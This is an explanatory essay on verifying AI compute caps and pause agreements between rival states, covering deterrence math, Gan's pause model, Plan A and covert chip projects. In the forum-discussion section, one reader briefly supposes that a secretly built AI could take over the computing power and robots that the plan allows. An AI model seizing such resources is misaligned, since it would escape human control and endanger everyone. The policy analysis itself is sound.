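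Nuclear test monitoring is a better example of channels that fail for different reasons. The international network has about 300 sensors of only four types. Three types detect waves in the ground, the sea or the air, and the fourth detects radioactive particles and gases. Allison and Herzog describe how analysts combine these signals to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Another hundred seismic stations could help detect weaker explosions, but they would all measure the same kind of wave. A radioactive sample adds a different kind of evidence, because an earthquake doesn't produce the same material.

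Environmental samples can reveal nuclear work that a state never declared, but a chip leaves no equally distinctive trace in the air or soil after a forbidden training run. To find undeclared computing, the verifier of a compute cap would therefore have to rely more on records of the chips and on people who know where they are.

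## How large a violation and how late a warning can a regime tolerate?

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. A regime can tolerate a violation that is too small or too slow to matter before someone discovers it and responds. How much computing power can safely stay hidden depends on what the cap is for, and the amount will probably shrink over time because better algorithms let the same chips achieve more.

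For example, AI companies might agree to spend a smaller share of their computing power on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts this share from 66% to 20%, and argues that thorough audits could limit the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If the 6% is measured against the company's total computing power, the true share could be 26%. If research speed is also proportional to the square root of the computing power behind it, the promised cut would slow research to 55% of its former speed. The hidden work would raise that to 63%, undoing less than a fifth of the slowdown.

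### When cheating doesn't pay

A prover that weighs costs and benefits will comply if

chance of detection in time × loss from being caught > gain from cheating

The gain is the value of cheating successfully minus the value of complying, and the loss is the value of cheating successfully minus the value of getting caught. If complying is worth 10 to a state, successful cheating 14 and getting caught 4, the gain is 4 and the loss is 10, so the chance of timely detection has to exceed 40% to deter it. A 20% chance of detection at the regime's weakest point wouldn't deter this state, but a 60% chance would.

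A warning is useful only if it leaves a response window, the time between the discovery of a violation and the point when any response would be too late. Under a cap on training runs, the window ends when a run exceeds the cap. If a hidden site has 100,000 H100s, the verifier has ten months to find it and stop the run under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only three days under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. An annual count of chips could come too late in both cases. It would be early enough for a hidden site with 1,000 H100s under the 10^27 cap, because that site would need more than 80 years to reach the cap.

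### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the deterrence condition to two rival countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that one country is six months behind the other. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader:

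follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of its distance from the leader

Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but less as the gap closes. A follower that secretly continues developing while the leader pauses therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Each country values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at another 4. The countries expect to share control equally unless one advances and the other doesn't respond. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

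| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. Without monitoring, however, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

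The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a violation. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × m in advance and then decides whether to comply. A country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own development, which leads to a race. Its threat to do so is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

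The chance of detection depends on m and on w, the number of months after the violation begins in which a discovery still comes early enough:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The gain from cheating is 3.2 − 2.5, or 0.7, and the loss from being caught is 3.2 − 1.0, or 2.2. The chance of timely detection therefore has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. If w is 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, which is one discovery every 31 months on average.

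This standard is low, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The regime therefore offers little protection against a government that values control more than Gan assumes or misjudges its chances.

Each country will also spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race. That limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. Even at this limit, a violation at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success.

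To deter cheating, m × w must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With m limited to 0.0556, w must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

### Why the window gets shorter

The two countries keep installing chips for customers and for safety research during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples. A year into the pause, the follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the follower could close it sooner.

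| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

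A fixed standard for detection can therefore become too slow. Suppose the verifier commits to detecting any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the verifier detects it ten months later, the verifier has met its standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that. The Supermicro smuggling case, which took most of a year to become public, suggests this is a realistic problem.

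The date changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader could also win by cheating, and its window shrinks too | Month 12.4 |
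| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but no diffusion | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

With monitoring at half price, the critical window is 3.45 months, and the follower's window never gets that short during the period the model covers. That period ends at month 31.8, when the time left in the pause equals the time the follower needs to catch up. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it, so Gan's game no longer applies.

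### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges choosing the values for survival and control without evidence. The monitoring cost, the growth of computing power, the risks in the game and the leader's 12-month window are also assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios about AI. The model gives much stronger support to the claim that growing computing power shortens the window than to any particular month.

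The game assumes lower risks than the larger model behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

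Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in the main example, the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The shrinking window matters mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

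The model leaves out false alarms and the danger that inspections reveal military secrets, which would both make an agreement harder to sustain. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which might make an agreement easier to sustain. The model assumes that the follower cheats with its whole normal research programme, but with chip tracking and inspections in place, the follower would probably have to use a much smaller hidden stock of chips.

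### A covert project under Plan A

The AI Futures Project studied a violation of this smaller kind. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe Plan A, a scenario they recommend but don't predict. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They publish all AI research, let capabilities rise only up to a shared limit, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Gan puts that pause at five years, much longer than cooperation lasts in any of the examples above.

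The two governments would take joint control of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to develop military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

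In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's stock is used for AI research, so declared research has about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project. One of the plan's authors told a reader that the project would therefore progress slowly. It would also very likely be discovered, the author said, though the team was less sure about discovery.

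The covert project could also be larger. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives an 80% probability that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later detection.

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the loosest proposed compute cap in about two months. That violation would be too large for a cap meant to keep anyone from training a model above a fixed size, but Plan A can tolerate it because the plan is meant to stop a covert project from overtaking the declared ones.

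Past smuggling suggests that 0.25% may be optimistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025. But they didn't face joint audits of every chip factory, and many of their chips are probably in ordinary data centres that China would have to declare. A share of 0.25% is plausible if tracking improves a great deal before the agreement starts.

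Gan's equations offer a rough check on how slowly the project would advance. Suppose the project starts six months behind a paused leader that has 200 times as much computing power for research.

| Covert project's chips | Learns from the leader? | Time to reach the paused leader |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | No | About 6 years |
| Stock doubles every six months | No | About 28 months |
| Fixed stock | Yes, at Gan's rate | About 20 months |

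Keeping new chips away from the project more than doubles the time, but that benefit disappears if the project can learn from the leader. The last figure is probably too low, because in Gan's equations a country with hardly any chips learns as fast as one with many. Still, the calculation shows why Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms and let declared projects advance mainly by adding chips, since a covert project can copy a published method but not 100 million chips.

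The comparison between the declared and covert stocks also depends on how many projects share the declared chips. If ten companies divided the 100 million research chips equally, each would have only 20 times as much computing power as the covert project. A state could concentrate its hidden chips on a single project, and China already has some experience of pooling computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that combines computing power from across the country. Because Plan A makes research public, the declared companies would learn from one another, which would partly make up for splitting the chips.

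Plan A would also allow a faster response to cheating than restarting a race. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips in declared data centres would eventually have software that lets either government halt them. A government that discovered cheating would still have to find the hidden chips, but it could then switch off its rival's declared ones, so a cheater would lose more if caught.

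### What critics of Plan A say

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics, personal interest and greed. The plan does assume unusually good decisions by the United States, but it is meant to assume normal behavior from other countries, including cheating.

Another objection is that Plan A allows an enormous amount of computing power to accumulate. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect those chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. In *Plan A*, a post about further work, Larsen (2026) responds by suggesting a version that limits computing power more and algorithms less, which would also be easier to enforce. That would reduce the stock available after a collapse, but a hidden stock of any given size would be larger relative to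 the permitted stock.

In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed going further than the plan and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. The reader estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so a collapsed agreement wouldn't lead straight back to a race. One of the plan's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A, but pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if nobody else had many. A secret project using them might be only a few years from automating AI research after a decade of improving its algorithms.

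The reader replied that most chips would probably break after about five years, and that spies had a better than 70% chance of finding the project. The reader also argued that Plan A might even be more vulnerable, because a secretly built AI could take over some of the computing power and robots that the plan allows everyone else to build. A small hidden project could therefore be dangerous even if the declared stock of computing power is large.

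### How better algorithms lower the threshold

Ho and colleagues, who built the combined scale of AI capability, estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 H100s for a month today would need only 1,000 after about 15 months:

12 months × ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 15 months

| H100s needed for the same result in a month | If efficiency grows sixfold a year | If the computation needed halves every nine months |
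|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Today | Today |
| 1,000 | 15 months | 2½ years |
| 100 | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 16 | 3½ years | 7 years |

The last column uses the older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress. Even at that rate, within a few years a project that satellites could probably find today would need too few chips for them to detect. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the faster rate, before a five-year agreement ended, such a group could do in a month what takes 10,000 H100s a month today.

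These dates assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate during an agreement. Progress might slow, because researchers need chips to test new methods. One participant in the forum discussion thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Another doubted that regulators could slow that progress by more than a factor of two, partly because a dangerous improvement can look like a minor product update. At half the assumed rate, the number of chips needed would fall tenfold in about 31 months.

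A third participant expected researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication. A Plan A co-author replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that even if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could still run it secretly.

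### Does total computing power still decide the outcome?

Better algorithms help declared projects as well as hidden ones. In 15 months, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s might match what 10,000 can do today, but a declared site with 100,000 could do far more. The hidden site would be no closer to pulling ahead of its rivals. It might still produce a model capable enough to cause harm, such as by helping to make a weapon, and better models elsewhere may not prevent that.

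There is good evidence that chips still limit what developers can do. In leaked remarks reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (Transformer), DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a lack of AI chips was holding China back. He said that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000.

But Chinese developers are only about half a year behind the United States, which has roughly 16 times as much computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If algorithmic progress yields sixfold gains a year, making up for a 16-fold difference in computing power would take about 19 months. A covert project could narrow the gap as Chinese developers do now, by learning from published research and from the answers of declared models.

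An agreement could respond by lowering its thresholds. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP to keep limiting the same level of capability, the parties would have to reduce it to about 1.7 × 10^24 after a year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. They could agree on a schedule at the start, so that neither side could block later reductions. But every reduction would bring more ordinary computing under the rules and require the verifier to find smaller sites.

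Plan A addresses part of this problem. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to assemble secretly. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments could limit it through tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. Without an AI-driven economic boom, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

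Critics have called Plan A's chip rules a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten answers that inspecting a few chip factories and large data centres resembles the way the United States already regulates makers of addictive medicines. This is a good answer while dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, but it would be much weaker if a few dozen were enough, because inspectors would then have to check universities and ordinary businesses. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible once the kind of hardware universities have can train a dangerous AI, and that preventing this entirely might require authoritarian measures. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.
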